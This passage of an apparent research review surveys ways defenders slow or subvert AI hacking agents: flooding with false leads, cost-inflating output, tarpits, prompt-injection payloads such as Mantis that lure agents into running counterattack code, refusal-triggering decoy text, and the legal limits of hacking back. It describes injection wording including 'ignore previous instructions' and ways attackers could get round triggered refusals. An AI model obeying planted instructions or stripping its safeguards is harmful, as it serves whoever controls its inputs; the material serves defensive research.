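*Ĥ* is the estimated number of remaining steps, scaled from 0 to 1 against the other open branches. *E* is the agent's confidence in its evidence, *C* is the share of the context window already in use, and *S* is the success rate on the branch so far. The agent gathers more information when the score is above 0.6 and exploits what it has when the score is below 0.3. It abandons the branch if the score remains above 0.8 after three attempts.

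On 13 practice machines, the new agent searched much more broadly than the original PentestGPT:

| Average per machine | PentestGPT | PentestGPT v2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Branches explored | 3.2 | 7.8 |
| Steps before switching | 12.4 | 5.1 |
| Rate of backtracking | 8% | 34% |
| Successful switches | 0.4 | 2.6 |

The new agent also had better tools, so the table does not show the effect of the index alone. In a separate test with the tools held constant, adding the difficulty-guided search raised the number of machines the agent took over from 9 to 11. Extended reasoning improved every system's results on a set of web challenges by 6 to 10 percentage points, but did not close the gap between the older agents and the new one.

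Models have some ability to judge difficulty. In a pilot study with GPT-4o, the model's estimates of the number of remaining steps were off by 4.2 on average, but their ranking agreed fairly well with the true ranking (correlation 0.71). Even a 2024 model could therefore provide some of the information an agent needs to leave a bad path, but the older harnesses did not use it.

The improvement is uncertain, though. Li and colleagues found that PentestGPT v2 was still prone to redundant loops when they tested it on ten newer machines with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude Code, a general coding agent, instead tended to give up too early. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, found that the small model qwen2.5-coder declared the attack finished too soon in 52 of 100 runs. These cases suggest that tunnel vision, though common among attack agents, is not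 an inevitable result of how models generate text.

### Parallel agents and limits on persistence

An attacker can also work around tunnel vision by giving different leads to different agents. *CTFExplorer* (Rani, Milner et al., 2026) puts 40 vulnerable web services in one environment and assigns each service its own sequence of short-lived agents, with several sequences running at once. Each agent reviews its progress after using 50% and 80% of its budget. After three agents have failed on a service, a critic can suggest a new direction. A separate rule closes the service as a dead end if repeated attempts produce no significant findings.

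Four of the six models worked through all 40 services because the harness ensured that coverage. The best model still captured only 11 correct flags, so searching broadly did not make the agents good at exploitation. It would limit a trap's effect, however, because nested directories on one service would delay only the agents assigned to that service. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, ran another multi-agent harness on a live university network of about 8,000 hosts, so such designs have also been used outside small practice environments.

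Safeguards that look for failure or exact repetition may still miss a well-made trail. If PentestGPT v2 counts each newly opened directory as a success, *S* stays close to 1 and the last term of its index stays close to zero. The other three terms add up to at most 0.8, so the agent would almost never abandon the branch. Its selection rule favours branches it has rarely tried, so it would still visit others, but it could keep returning to this one.

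Erdem's harness has a similar gap. It tells the model to stop repeating itself when three consecutive responses begin with the same 200 characters. An agent going around a circle of three files could word each response differently and avoid triggering the check.

A fixed budget for each lead is harder to get around, since it runs out whether or not the steps succeed. However, Rani and colleagues' agents can request up to four increases if their own review is favourable, and a promising trail might lead to such a review. Wang and colleagues argue that fixed traps become less able to divert advanced agents as the agents explore, so they fit their decoys to what the agent currently believes.

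## Limited memory and the use of flooding and futile work

A trail of nested directories delays an agent because the agent keeps choosing to follow it. A defender can also slow an agent down by giving it more text than it can use well. This exploits three limits, which Ayzenshteyn and colleagues treat as a single weakness, limited memory. Relieving one limit can make another worse.

First, the text may no longer fit in the context window, so the agent may lose an early finding such as a password. Some harnesses discard text long before they have to. PentestGPT, for example, kept only the last five commands in its chat history, for speed. A larger window helps with this limit.

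Second, a model can overlook text that fits in its context window when irrelevant material (distractors) competes for its attention. A larger window does not help and may make this worse by letting in more distractors.

Third, rereading takes time and money. A model keeps no memory between calls, so the harness sends it the whole history again at every step. The attacker therefore pays to process the planted text each time, even if the model ignores it.

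### Flooding the agent with false leads

Flooding means planting so many false leads that the real ones get lost among them. A typical flood is a long list of well-known CVEs that the host supposedly has, or a set of invented ports, services and version numbers. Unlike a lure, each item can be dull, because the effect comes from the number of items. Flooding is useful against agents like PentestGPT, which keep every lead they cannot rule out.

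Flooding had the highest defence success rate of the techniques Ayzenshteyn and colleagues compared, but this mostly shows that the false leads got into the agent's notes. A separate experiment tested whether false leads changed the agent's decisions. The researchers started with a PentestGPT task list of about 700 tokens that contained one obviously good task, logging in to a server with credentials the agent had already verified. They then added irrelevant, low-priority tasks, such as following up fake CVEs, and recorded which task the model put first after each addition. The model chose the login every time at the start, but only about 20% of the time after some 10,000 tokens of distractors, or about 60 tasks.

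The four models had context windows between 128,000 and two million tokens, so the list fitted easily into all of them. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the largest window, and 10,000 tokens would fill only 0.5% of it. The model still had trouble picking the right task, and it did worse as the list grew.

A drop to 20% hurts the attacker less than it seems to. The models could still tell good tasks from bad ones to some extent, since a random choice from 60 tasks would be right less than 2% of the time. The experiment also recorded only the first choice. If an agent had a 20% chance of picking the login each time it went back to its list, it would need five choices on average. Those choices might take a few minutes in total if each were a quick exploit, but could take hours if each were a long trail.

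Wang and colleagues planted a list of fake vulnerabilities for agents running on models from 2026, and the agents ignored it because it had nothing to do with the attack they were pursuing. The list was a single comment in a web page and never became 60 entries in an agent's own plan. The result suggests that newer agents are better at keeping false leads out of their plans, but the test did not measure how well they would choose what to pursue if the leads got in.

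### How much newer models still overlook

The size of a model's context window is a poor guide to how well the model uses it. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) notes that Gemini 1.5 had near-perfect recall in needle-in-a-haystack tests, where a model must find a fact hidden in a long text, but that models still perform worse when material is added indiscriminately. Choosing from a task list is harder than finding a hidden fact, because nobody tells the model what to look for and it has to compare all the candidates.

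The best models have improved a great deal. *AgentLongBench* (2026) tests models on puzzles that require clues from throughout a long interaction. Grok-4.1 kept its score above 50 with a history of two million tokens, while the scores of DeepSeek-V3.2 and the Qwen3 models were negligible by one million. This gap matters to defenders because attackers using ARTEX mostly ran Chinese models such as DeepSeek's. However, those models may be newer than the ones in the benchmark, and few floods would come close to a million tokens.

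Attackers cannot easily fix the problem by adding a separate memory. *AgentLongBench* also tested systems that store the history outside the context window and retrieve the parts that seem relevant. They mostly did worse than the same model with its ordinary window, probably because retrieval left out necessary clues.

Agents perform worse with long histories even when nobody is trying to deceive them. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, reports that web agents completed 40–50% of short tasks but fewer than 10% when the same tasks came inside a longer history, even though the relevant information was still in the context window. Software agents in long conversations increasingly reread files they had already processed and repeated failed calls.

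*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) attributes such failures to the number of dependent steps in a task rather than to the length of the text, which is the usual explanation. The study gave nine models the same tasks with either a full or a shortened history. Each time the number of steps doubled, the log-odds of success fell by 0.69 with the shortened history, but by only 0.44 with the full one. If each step succeeds with probability *r*, a task of *H* steps succeeds with probability of about *r*<sup>*H*</sup>, which shrinks quickly as *H* grows.

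That would weaken the case for flooding, since a false lead adds steps that the real attack does not depend on. But Mittal's tasks were synthetic and contained little to distract a model from the goal, so they are weaker evidence about distractors than about length. The models were also old. DeepSeek-V3 solved a 16-step task in 27% of trials, whereas Claude Mythos Preview has since sometimes completed AISI's 32-step network attack. The more lasting lesson is that an agent can lose track of its own work when the harness shortens its history.

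Overflow is therefore a minor obstacle for a strong model on a small network. Distractors probably still have some effect, especially on cheaper models, but the drop to 20% seen with 2024's models is not a reliable guide to their effect on newer ones.

### Oversized output

Ayzenshteyn and colleagues lured PentestGPT into listing every writable file on a machine. The list of more than 2,000 files stayed in the agent's history, and every later step of the attack took 60 times as long as a result. A model has to process its entire input before it can produce its first new token, so a long listing early in the history delays every later reply.

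This was a single demonstration with an old agent. When Wang and colleagues planted a similar suggestion, the agents dropped it after one or two checks. But a lure may be unnecessary, because an agent searching a large file system may produce an enormous listing unprompted.

The money involved follows a simple formula. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, studied the reverse situation, in which a malicious online service runs up the bill of a legitimate agent by padding its replies. If the first prompt has *P* tokens, each tool result adds *T* tokens and the harness keeps everything, the total input over *N* calls is

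*NP* + ½*N*(*N* − 1)*T*

The second term grows with the square of the number of calls, because the input to each new call includes all the earlier results. In a small check, the researchers added 400 tokens to each of three results, and the next three calls contained 404, 812 and 1,214 extra tokens.

The cost of a session can rise by a large factor and still be small in dollars. The 69 attack sessions with a known price cost $0.82 on average and $3.40 at most, while the most expensive ordinary session cost $0.025.

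### A worked example of the cost

Suppose an agent reads a planted file of 100,000 tokens and the file stays in its history for 30 steps. The model processes 100,000 × 30 = 3 million extra input tokens. At $2 per million, this costs the attacker $6. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists that price for GPT-6.2 Sol, and Anthropic's *Pricing* lists the same price for Claude Sonnet 5.5. If the defender spread the 100,000 tokens evenly over the session's tool results, the cost would halve, because the agent would reread the later results fewer times.

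An attacker can reduce the $6 in several ways:

| What the harness does with the file | Extra input tokens | Cost |
|---|---:|---:|
| Keeps all of it | 3,000,000 | $6.00 |
| Hides it after 10 steps | 1,000,000 | $2.00 |
| Cuts it to 10,000 tokens | 300,000 | $0.60 |
| Keeps all of it, with caching | 3,000,000 | $0.54 |
| Replaces it with a 1,000-token summary | 130,000 | $0.27 |

The summary row includes one full reading of the file and one cent for writing the summary.

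With caching, the provider stores its intermediate calculations for a prompt and reuses them when the next prompt begins with the same text. For both models, storing the file costs $2.50 per million tokens and each reuse costs $0.10 per million. The first reading therefore costs 25 cents, and the other 29 cost one cent each.

Caching reduces an agent's costs more than its delays. *Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026) measured both in research agents running on four models. The best caching method for each model cut costs by 41–80% but cut the wait for the first token by only 6–31%. Most of the savings came from caching fixed instructions at the start of the prompt, so the figures could differ for an agent whose history has been flooded.

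A stored prompt also expires, after five minutes with Anthropic's cheapest option and 30 minutes with OpenAI's. If every step in the example took longer than that, the agent would have to store the file again each time, raising the total to $7.50, more than without caching. The attacker can instead pay for longer storage, which still keeps the total below a dollar.

Cutting long output is even simpler, and Anthropic's web-fetching tool has a setting for it, but the attacker risks losing something important. If a listing has 2,000 files and the useful one comes near the end, a harness that keeps only the first few hundred lines will hide it from the model. A better-designed agent can save the full listing to a file and search it.

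Hiding old tool output from an agent seems to do little harm in most cases. Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity Trap*, tested this on agents that repair software, where tool output made up about 84% of the tokens in an average turn. Replacing output more than ten turns old with a placeholder cut costs by at least half in four of five set-ups. The success rate fell by a statistically significant amount in only one set-up, Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning, where it dropped from 40.4% to 36.4%. Summarizing the history instead saved about as much money, but lowered the success rate in that set-up to 31.4%.

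Deleting old results is riskier than summarising them. On 12 tasks that required earlier results, agents in the study by Zhang, Xia and colleagues succeeded 10 or 11 times, depending on the provider, when the harness replaced those results with short factual summaries, but only twice when it deleted them. Summaries are therefore a good defence against flooding, but they can still carry a false claim forward.

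*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) combines several limits in one harness, including caps on the size of each result, the number of calls and total tokens. On tasks with no attack, the harness left one model's success rate at 76% and raised another's from 83% to 86%, with almost no change in the tokens used. An attacker could probably adopt the caps without reducing its agent's success rate or increasing its token use by much. But the harness also checks the agent's progress against trusted records, such as a company's order database, and an intruder on someone else's network has no equivalent.

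Even without any of these protections, an agent's costs do not accelerate forever. As *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) explains, the cost of each step rises while the context window fills, then levels off once old text starts to drop out.

### Bait for futile work

Futile work uses up time without filling the context window. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues wrote in a planted note that an account had a weak password from a well-known list. In response, the agent started a password-guessing program. All three attack tools in the study would use computing time on such a task if the reward seemed valuable enough.

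Guessing ten million passwords at 50 per second would take more than 55 hours. This uses hardly any tokens, because the model issues one command and waits for the result, so caching and summaries do not help. The attacker instead needs a time limit on commands, or a harness that runs the program in the background while the agent works on something else.

Agents in 2026 were harder to fool. When Wang and colleagues planted a similar note, the agent looked for the account, found that it did not exist and moved on. A real account with a long random password would pass that check, and the agent could test the note's claim only by guessing passwords. An agent may also start such work without any bait, as PentestGPT did on the Falafel machine.

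Repeated attempts to guess a server's login password can delay the agent and also alert the defender, because they are easy to notice. If the bait is a hashed password, the agent can try to crack it on the attacker's own computer, where the defender cannot see the attempts.

### When delay helps

How much delay a defender needs depends on how fast both sides are. Let *A* be the time the intruder needs to reach its goal after the first alarm, *R* the time the defenders need to shut it out after the same alarm, and *D* the delay. The delay changes the outcome only if

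*A* < *R* < *A* + *D*

The defenders win even without the delay if *R* is smaller than *A*, and lose despite it if *R* is larger than *A* + *D*. Without an alarm, nobody responds, and the delay only postpones the break-in.

Suppose an agent needs 20 more steps of ten seconds each, so *A* is 3 minutes and 20 seconds. A 60-fold slowdown would increase this to 3 hours and 20 minutes, which is enough for a team that responds within an hour. Doubling the length of each step would not help that team. Against an attack as fast as the one on the internet provider, even a good team would need a long delay.

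The financial cost is a much weaker deterrent. A cost of $6 or 54 cents will not stop an attacker who wants to get into one particular company. Someone attacking 10,000 networks would pay $60,000 if every network had such a file and the harness kept all of it, but only $2,700 if the harness summarized it. An attacker who uses a stolen account pays nothing, and one who runs the model on their own hardware pays only for computing time. Delay also matters less to someone who attacks many networks in parallel, since the other attacks continue while one is stuck.

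Small sums can still matter if the operator has set a strict budget for each target. Six dollars of wasted reading would end an attack with a five-dollar limit, and enough futile steps would end one with a limit on tool calls. The adaptive decoys of Wang and colleagues used up about half of the attacker's tool calls, although a defender who generates decoys with a commercial model may spend as much as the attacker. A planted file costs almost nothing to keep, and if no legitimate user has a reason to open it, the first access can also serve as an alarm.

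## Planted instructions, triggered refusals and counterattack

A prompt injection could help a defender with nobody on duty, unlike a trap that only causes delay, because an agent that obeys a planted instruction may abandon the attack or act against its operator. Mantis, one of the systems from October 2024, tries to cause both outcomes. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) designed it in *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* for a black-box defender who also doesn't know which flaw in their system the intruder will use.

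### How Mantis works

Mantis runs a decoy service beside the real services on the machine it protects. In the main tests, the decoy was either a file server that allowed anonymous login or a web page with a login form vulnerable to SQL injection. Both weaknesses are common in capture-the-flag exercises, so an agent's training should bias it toward them. The decoy's banner can also contain a hidden hint that the service is vulnerable.

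At first the decoy behaves like any other vulnerable service. When a visitor exploits it, the decoy alerts a second component, the injection manager, which writes a payload and inserts it into the decoy's next reply. Formatting codes hide the payload from a person reading the reply on a screen, but a language model receives the raw text, including the payload.

A defender has two reasons to wait for the exploit. Ordinary users have no reason to break into a decoy, so a break-in is good evidence of hostile intent, although it doesn't show whether the intruder is a person or a program. The agent is also easier to steer once it has made some progress. Pasquini and colleagues found that a payload worked better with congratulations and an instruction presented as the last step of the exploit than with the familiar command to ignore previous instructions.

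The defender chooses in advance what instructions the payload will contain. One option is to send the agent to a tarpit, a service that traps it in endless work. The tarpit is a second file server, where Mantis generates new directories as the agent explores and repeats the instruction to keep looking with every listing. The server accepts only a few simple commands, so the agent can't search the whole tree at once and discover that it contains nothing.

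Mantis can also return thousands of directories in each listing to raise the attacker's costs. The increase depends on the harness. Attacks with PentestGPT cost the most because it copies recent results into each new prompt. They cost less with AutoPenAgent, which summarises the results, and very little with HackingBuddyGPT, which cuts off long prompts.

The other option is a counterattack. The payload gets the agent to run a small program on the attacker's machine that opens a connection through which the defender can issue commands. Models often refused when the payload contained the program itself, because they identified it as malicious, so Pasquini and colleagues made the request less direct. Once the connection opens, Mantis sends a test command to confirm that it works. A person or another program can then take over.

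### What the 95% measures

Pasquini and colleagues tested Mantis on three of Hack The Box's easiest machines, using three attack agents. Two of the agents ran on both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the third, HackingBuddyGPT, ran only on GPT-4o. Each run lasted at most 30 rounds, and the researchers repeated every combination of machine, agent, model, decoy and aim ten times, for a total of 450 runs. Mantis won a run only if the attacker failed to capture the flag and fell for the chosen trick, which happened in about 95.4% of runs. The attackers captured the flag in fewer than 3% of runs, compared with about 89% when Mantis was absent.

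The tests deliberately used easy machines because the agents of 2024 usually failed on harder ones even without a defence, so failures there would have provided little evidence about whether the defence worked. The best agent failed all five undefended runs on each of two harder machines.

Most of Mantis's failures came from the decoy rather than the injection. The counterattack succeeded in about 99% of runs with the file server decoy but only about 90% with the web form, which was harder to exploit. An agent that failed its first attempt on the form sometimes moved on to the real vulnerable service and never saw the payload. Mantis's success rate therefore depends on whether the agent exploits the decoy before the real service.

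Pasquini and colleagues write that agents explored the tarpit's false directories indefinitely. But the runs stopped at 30 rounds, so it is unknown whether the agents would have given up later.

Heckel (2024) tested the same idea independently in *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats*, a Cambridge dissertation supervised by Weller. Heckel had several downloadable models and a leading proprietary one attack easy practice machines, then added honeypots whose login greetings contained instructions for the agent. These instructions were effective at halting attacks. Heckel also found that the best downloadable models performed as well as the proprietary one on simple attacks with common hacking tools. This made countermeasures on the target more important, because no company can cut off an attacker who has downloaded the model.

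### Text that makes the model refuse

A defender can also stop an agent by triggering a refusal instead of giving the agent a new task. The defender plants text that mentions a subject the attacker's model, or the company serving it, will not handle. The model then declines to continue, or the service rejects the request.

Ayzenshteyn and colleagues triggered refusals by putting a dangerous question in a login banner. They also tried a subtler note, addressed to a colleague, that prohibited penetration tests on the machine, and the model concluded that it had no authority to continue.

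The largest test comes from Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026), named after the company's term for such text. Its researchers built an Amazon cloud account with about 300 resources and ten possible attack paths, and gave each agent the keys of a user with few privileges. They told the agents to act as testers, do as much as they could without destroying anything, and stay stealthy where possible. They compared runs in the original account with runs in which they had added one decoy secret. The secret contained the refusal text and raised an alarm when an agent read it.

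| Model | Outcome | Without the decoy | With the refusal text |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Administrator access | 93% | 0% |
| GLM 5.2 | Administrator access | 64% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Any attack path completed | 90% | 0% |
| DeepSeek 4 Pro | Any attack path completed | 100% | 13% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Any attack path completed | 80% | 22% |
| All five | Administrator access | 57% | 5% |
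| All five | Administrator access and a lasting foothold | 36% | 1% |
| All five | Any attack path completed | 91% | 15% |

Text about dangerous biology stopped the Western models, and text about subjects politically sensitive in China stopped the Chinese models when Chinese companies served them. Tracebit mostly avoided text about hacking because an agent that reaches the decoy has already shown that it will hack. The trigger text often worked better with some injection wording around it.

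Tracebit needed many attempts to find text that worked. By the time an agent reads the decoy, its context window may already hold tens of thousands of tokens about the attack, and most strings that produced a refusal on their own failed in that setting. Tracebit therefore tested candidate strings on agents doing routine administration in a small simulated account and kept only those that still produced a refusal.

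The effect is very large, but the estimates for individual models are rough. The 152 runs were spread across five models and two conditions, an average of about 15 per model in each condition. An agent that fails all 15 runs could still plausibly have a true success rate as high as 18%.

The experiment also didn't include a harmless decoy for comparison, so part of the effect could come from the decoy itself. *Context bombs* (Cox, 2026), the post that announced the results on 13 July, mentions that agents in an earlier test did less damage when warned that they might be deceived. A strange secret could have a similar effect. This seems unlikely to explain most of the fall from 57% to 5%, though, because ordinary decoys in that earlier test detected the agents without stopping them. The strongest models took a critical action within 14 minutes on average, and the decoys gave defenders a head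 start of about eight minutes.

Against intruders that fast, a refusal could be far more useful than the alarm alone. The alarm still helps when the refusal fails, and in Tracebit's test no run completed an attack path without setting off the alarm.

The same text can stop an agent that the company uses. Tracebit suggests choosing a subject that affects models other than the company's own, and putting the text in a secret that no legitimate agent needs to read. A passage about biological weapons may also alarm staff who find it among their passwords. A simple encoding can hide the meaning from people, and in early tests the encoded text still caused a refusal in about 90% of cases.

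### Attackers without safeguards

Schneier (2026), in *Prompt Injections for Defense*, points out that triggered refusals work only against agents with guardrails, and expects more attackers to run local models that have none. This is the method's most serious limit, but its effect varies by attacker because a refusal can come from two places.

A refusal can come from the model, which learned during training to decline some requests, or from a filter run by the company that serves the model. Tracebit's illustration of a halted DeepSeek run shows the provider's error message, not a refusal written by the model. A filter can cause an agent particular trouble because the offending text stays in the agent's history. Unless the harness removes that text, the next request will probably trigger the filter too.

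An attacker who downloads an open model and runs it on their own hardware avoids the filter. The model's trained refusals remain, but Heckel describes known methods that quickly remove them by altering its weights. Tracebit had not tested models altered this way. It also had not tested OpenAI's models or Anthropic's Fable and Mythos, so its results leave out many frontier models.

Planted text may trigger a refusal even in a model with weak safeguards against hacking. Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* reports that most of the attackers it studied got models to comply without sophisticated techniques, and the FBI's findings on ARTEX were similar. But a model that helps with hacking can still refuse to discuss anthrax, or political subjects if it is a Chinese model rented from its Chinese provider. How useful the planted text is to a defender depends on how many attackers rent their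 models and how many run them locally, which is hard to tell from the target.

Even an attacker who rents a model can adapt. The harness could drop the last tool result after a refusal and continue, or pass the session to another model. This would be a small change for anyone who knew about the trick, but an unattended agent would stop if its owner did not know. Removing a model's safeguards does not protect it from prompt injection, because a model that never refuses still follows instructions. It may also be more willing to run a program that a cautious model would reject.

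### Why the results on injection differ

Mantis and Tracebit both gained from instructions aimed at the model. Yet injection wording usually made Ayzenshteyn and colleagues' payloads less successful. A narrower test on GPT-4o, using the techniques and data points that had worked best, gives a more mixed picture:

| Aim of the payload | Success with injection wording | Success without it |
|---|---:|---:|
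| Flood the agent with false leads | 57.6% | 83.2% |
| Hide information with special characters | 79.2% | 72.2% |
| Slow the model with oversized output | 72.7% | 69.2% |
| Trigger a refusal | 70.7% | 32.6% |

The wording made flooding much less effective and more than doubled the success of triggered refusals. A likely reason is that models reacted to both in the same way, since a model that spots manipulation often refuses to continue or flags the text as a trap. That reaction defeats a payload meant to make the model believe a false lead, but it is what the defender wants from a payload meant to make the model stop.

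Wording matters as well. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues used templates such as "ignore previous instructions". Both they and Pasquini and colleagues found this wording weaker than encouragement that fitted the agent's goal. Mantis also waited until the agent had broken into something, when a reward would normally follow, whereas Ayzenshteyn and colleagues put their payloads in many kinds of files and banners and measured the response to each.

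Protections against injection made the model less likely to follow planted orders but no less likely to act on false statements. When Ayzenshteyn and colleagues marked off the target's text with delimiters, the success rate of payloads with injection wording fell from 70.5% to 60.6%. Reminding the model of its real instructions reduced it to 55.7%. Payloads without the wording became slightly more successful under both protections, rising from 63.3% to about 70% and 72%. The protections also hindered the attacker, since they made HackingBuddyGPT refuse in 73% and 88% of cases, often when it should have continued.

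Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025) demonstrated in *Cybersecurity AI* that, as of August 2025, a malicious web server could still hijack an agent built for security testing by injecting instructions into the replies it sends.

The same approach did much worse a year later. An experiment in *Say Shibboleth* used a widely published injection to ask attacking agents which model they ran on. Claude Opus 5, two GLM models and two DeepSeek models never gave their real names in 30 runs. The researchers set aside runs in which a host name had revealed the experiment. In all 21 remaining runs, the agent identified the text as a prompt injection, and in 12 of them it went on to call the server a honeypot or a trap because of the injection.

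The injection therefore damaged the decoy it was supposed to help. The agents kept attacking but warned their operators. They also sent a total of 27 messages to the address the injection named. The contents were empty or false, but the messages would have been enough for a defender who only wanted to know whether a language model was present. When the same server required a model name as an ordinary part of its protocol, the agents gave the true one in 14 of 15 runs.

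These results are consistent with each other if newer models have become less likely to follow text that looks like an order from an unknown source, but still do what a task seems to require. Mantis's 95% was measured on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its payloads would probably do worse against the models of late 2026. Triggered refusals depend less on deception, because a provider's filter can reject the text even if the model correctly identifies its purpose.

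### Code that runs on the attacker's side

A counterattack works because an attack agent's job is to run commands. The defender plants a message or file to convince the agent that running some program will help it reach its goal, and the program then works for the defender. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues did this by planting a note from an invented IT colleague, with no injection wording. All three of the divided agents they tested ran untrusted code. Payloads meant to make an agent run code, on either side, succeeded 75% of the time with GPT-4o, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet avoided the commands 44% of the time.

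Newer models are still vulnerable to this kind of attack. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues, June 2026) studied 12 open-source attack tools and seven models from the position of someone who controls the target. The method relied on misleading context and the agent's tendency to pursue success, rather than on explicit instructions. It got code to run almost every time, even with Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the researchers could disguise the code well enough to pass a model's direct inspection.

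How much the defender gains depends on where the code runs. In most of these tools, an orchestrator holds the agent's memory and keys and calls the model, while a separate worker runs the commands. The worker usually runs in a container, an isolated environment that the operator can discard after each job. Code that the agent runs starts in the worker, so to take over the operator's computer it has to reach a more privileged part of the system and then escape from the container. For lasting access, it also has to survive the clean-up between jobs.

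Ten of the 12 tools allowed a full takeover of the operator's computer. Three of those ran without a container, and seven of the nine tools that used one allowed an escape, mostly because the containers had more privileges than they needed. Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues could also steal at least the keys to the language model service from 11 of the 12 tools. With these keys, a defender could cut off the agent or help the provider identify the account behind it.

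The tools ran in their default configurations, with optional security features switched on. A careful attacker could reduce the risk by using the architecture in the same study, which treats the model as already hostile and gives the worker access to nothing valuable. The defender would then capture only a disposable container. Any secrets the agent had brought into it might still be useful to the defender, but the attacker could start again in minutes.

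BlackSea, the open-source defensive tool that came out of this work, turns a machine into an active decoy with files that look useful to an intruder but contain the defender's code. If the attacker's system runs one of these files, BlackSea can collect information there about the attacker and the agent. Such information is much stronger evidence than a guess based on the agent's behaviour. The attacks on the 12 tools suggest that the method can work, but they don't measure how often a real intruder would take and run the files.

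*Say Shibboleth*, which has the same lead author as Mantis and BlackSea, concludes that such methods are not generally applicable, because they can count as hacking back.

### The law on hacking back

Hacking back means entering or damaging an attacker's computer in response to an attack. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it, or to intentionally damage one by sending it a program or command. The Act exempts the authorised work of law enforcement and intelligence agencies, but not hacking back by private victims.

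The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 let companies operate defensive measures on their own systems, but excluded any measure that gives unauthorised access to someone else's system or substantially harms it. The Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, introduced in Congress in 2017 and again in 2019 but never enacted, would have gone further by protecting some victims who left their own networks to identify or disrupt an attacker.

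The United Kingdom's Computer Misuse Act 1990 is at least as strict. A person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform any function with intent to gain access they know is unauthorised. The intent need not concern any particular computer, so arguing that the trap was not aimed at anyone specific would not obviously help a defender. A separate offence covers unauthorised acts that impair a computer, and carries up to ten years in prison. The Act has no exception for the victim of an earlier attack.

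Under both laws, a defender seems to have only a weak argument that the attacker authorised the program because the attacker's agent chose to run it. A computer's owner hardly consents to a stranger controlling it just because a program on it was deceived into obeying a planted message, and Mantis and BlackSea are designed to gain that kind of access. The defender may also be subject to the law of a third country if the attacker's machine is there.

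Before counterattacking, a company has to consider that the machine may belong to someone other than the attacker. Few attackers would report an illegal counterattack to the police, since they are breaking the law themselves, but another owner might.

### Whose machine is it?

A counterattack has an advantage over tracing an address when an intruder sends traffic through a chain of hacked computers. The defender sees only the address of the last computer in the chain, but the planted program runs wherever the agent runs its commands, which may be much closer to the intruder.

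That machine may still belong to an innocent party. Criminals use stolen cloud accounts and hacked servers, and can easily install an agent on either. If the agent is running on a hospital's hacked server, a defender who shuts the server down could interrupt the hospital's work. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese mention using the captured machine as a way into the attacker's network, which here would be the hospital's. The defender couldn't tell from a new connection who owned the machine, and looking around to find out would itself be unauthorised access.

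The agent's owner may also be an honest tester who typed the wrong address or misunderstood which machines a client wanted tested. Hired testers use tools like the 12 that Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues broke into. Mantis waits for a visitor to exploit the decoy before it responds, which filters out ordinary users but not testers, who exploit systems as part of their job. A note in a shared file is riskier still, because a real employee could follow the invented colleague's advice and run the program on a company computer.

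Some methods gather evidence without taking over anyone's machine. Weinberg (2025), in *Passive Hack-Back Strategies for Cyber Attribution*, considers honeytokens and tracking beacons, which send a signal when a thief opens stolen data. They reveal less than a counterattack and work only if the thief handles the data in a traceable way. Weinberg also lists payloads that respond to the environment they land in. If such a payload runs code on a stranger's computer, calling it passive probably does little to reduce the legal risk.

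Defenders can exploit the agent's willingness to run programs more safely by keeping the program on their own systems. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues planted a script on the target with a name suggesting that it would switch off the security software. When the agent ran it there, the script raised an alarm instead. The defender learns nothing about the attacker's computer, but gets a clear warning without touching anyone else's machine.

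## Testing the defences without knowledge of the attacker

A black-box defender does not know which model will read a planted note. Payloads therefore have to work on agents their writers did not have in mind, and a fair test must include such agents. The decoy systems of 2026 still lack this knowledge of the attacker. *Say Shibboleth* points out that neither AgentSnare nor *AgentTrap* (2026), which answers an intruder with a connected series of fake responses, identifies the model or harness behind an attack.

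Many of the success rates given so far come from one black-box evaluation in *Cloak, Honey, Trap*. In the larger part of the evaluation, agents each read a single altered item. In the smaller part, an agent attacked 11 whole machines, with and without traps, which led to the claim of 100% protection that made the work well known.

### Writing on one model and testing on others

Ayzenshteyn and colleagues developed their payloads on GPT-4o, then tested them on three other 2024 models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B. Repeatedly revising a payload on one model can produce text that exploits a quirk of that model. Text that also works on models from three other companies probably relies on something the models share. Defenders need such text when they don't know which model the attacker uses.

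The researchers had to know the attackers to simulate them. They ran the complete PentestGPT and collected the instructions for the other agents from papers, code and, in one case, the agent's developers. They kept this knowledge out of the payloads, which they based on general weaknesses such as trust in input. However, they still knew more than a real defender would, because they had studied how these agents take notes and choose tasks.

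The payloads worked in 62–68% of trials with the three new models, compared with 55% on GPT-4o, so their success did not depend on features specific to GPT-4o.

### One altered item at a time

The 249 payloads present the same claims in several ways, for example as a message from a colleague or as a security audit finding. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues inserted each payload into 17 kinds of data point, which gave 249 × 17 = 4,233 altered items. They ran three agents (PentestGPT, AutoAttacker and PenHeal) on each of the four models and had them read the items.

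In every trial the agent received the complete output of the tool that would have found the item. The defence success rate is therefore the chance that a payload works once the agent has read it, and doesn't account for the chance that the agent never looks where the payload is.

The main results cover 11 of the 15 techniques. Loops and a few others needed separate experiments. The table gives the average success rate for all the combinations of technique and data point, and for the best ones:

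| Combinations | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Best technique in the best data point | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
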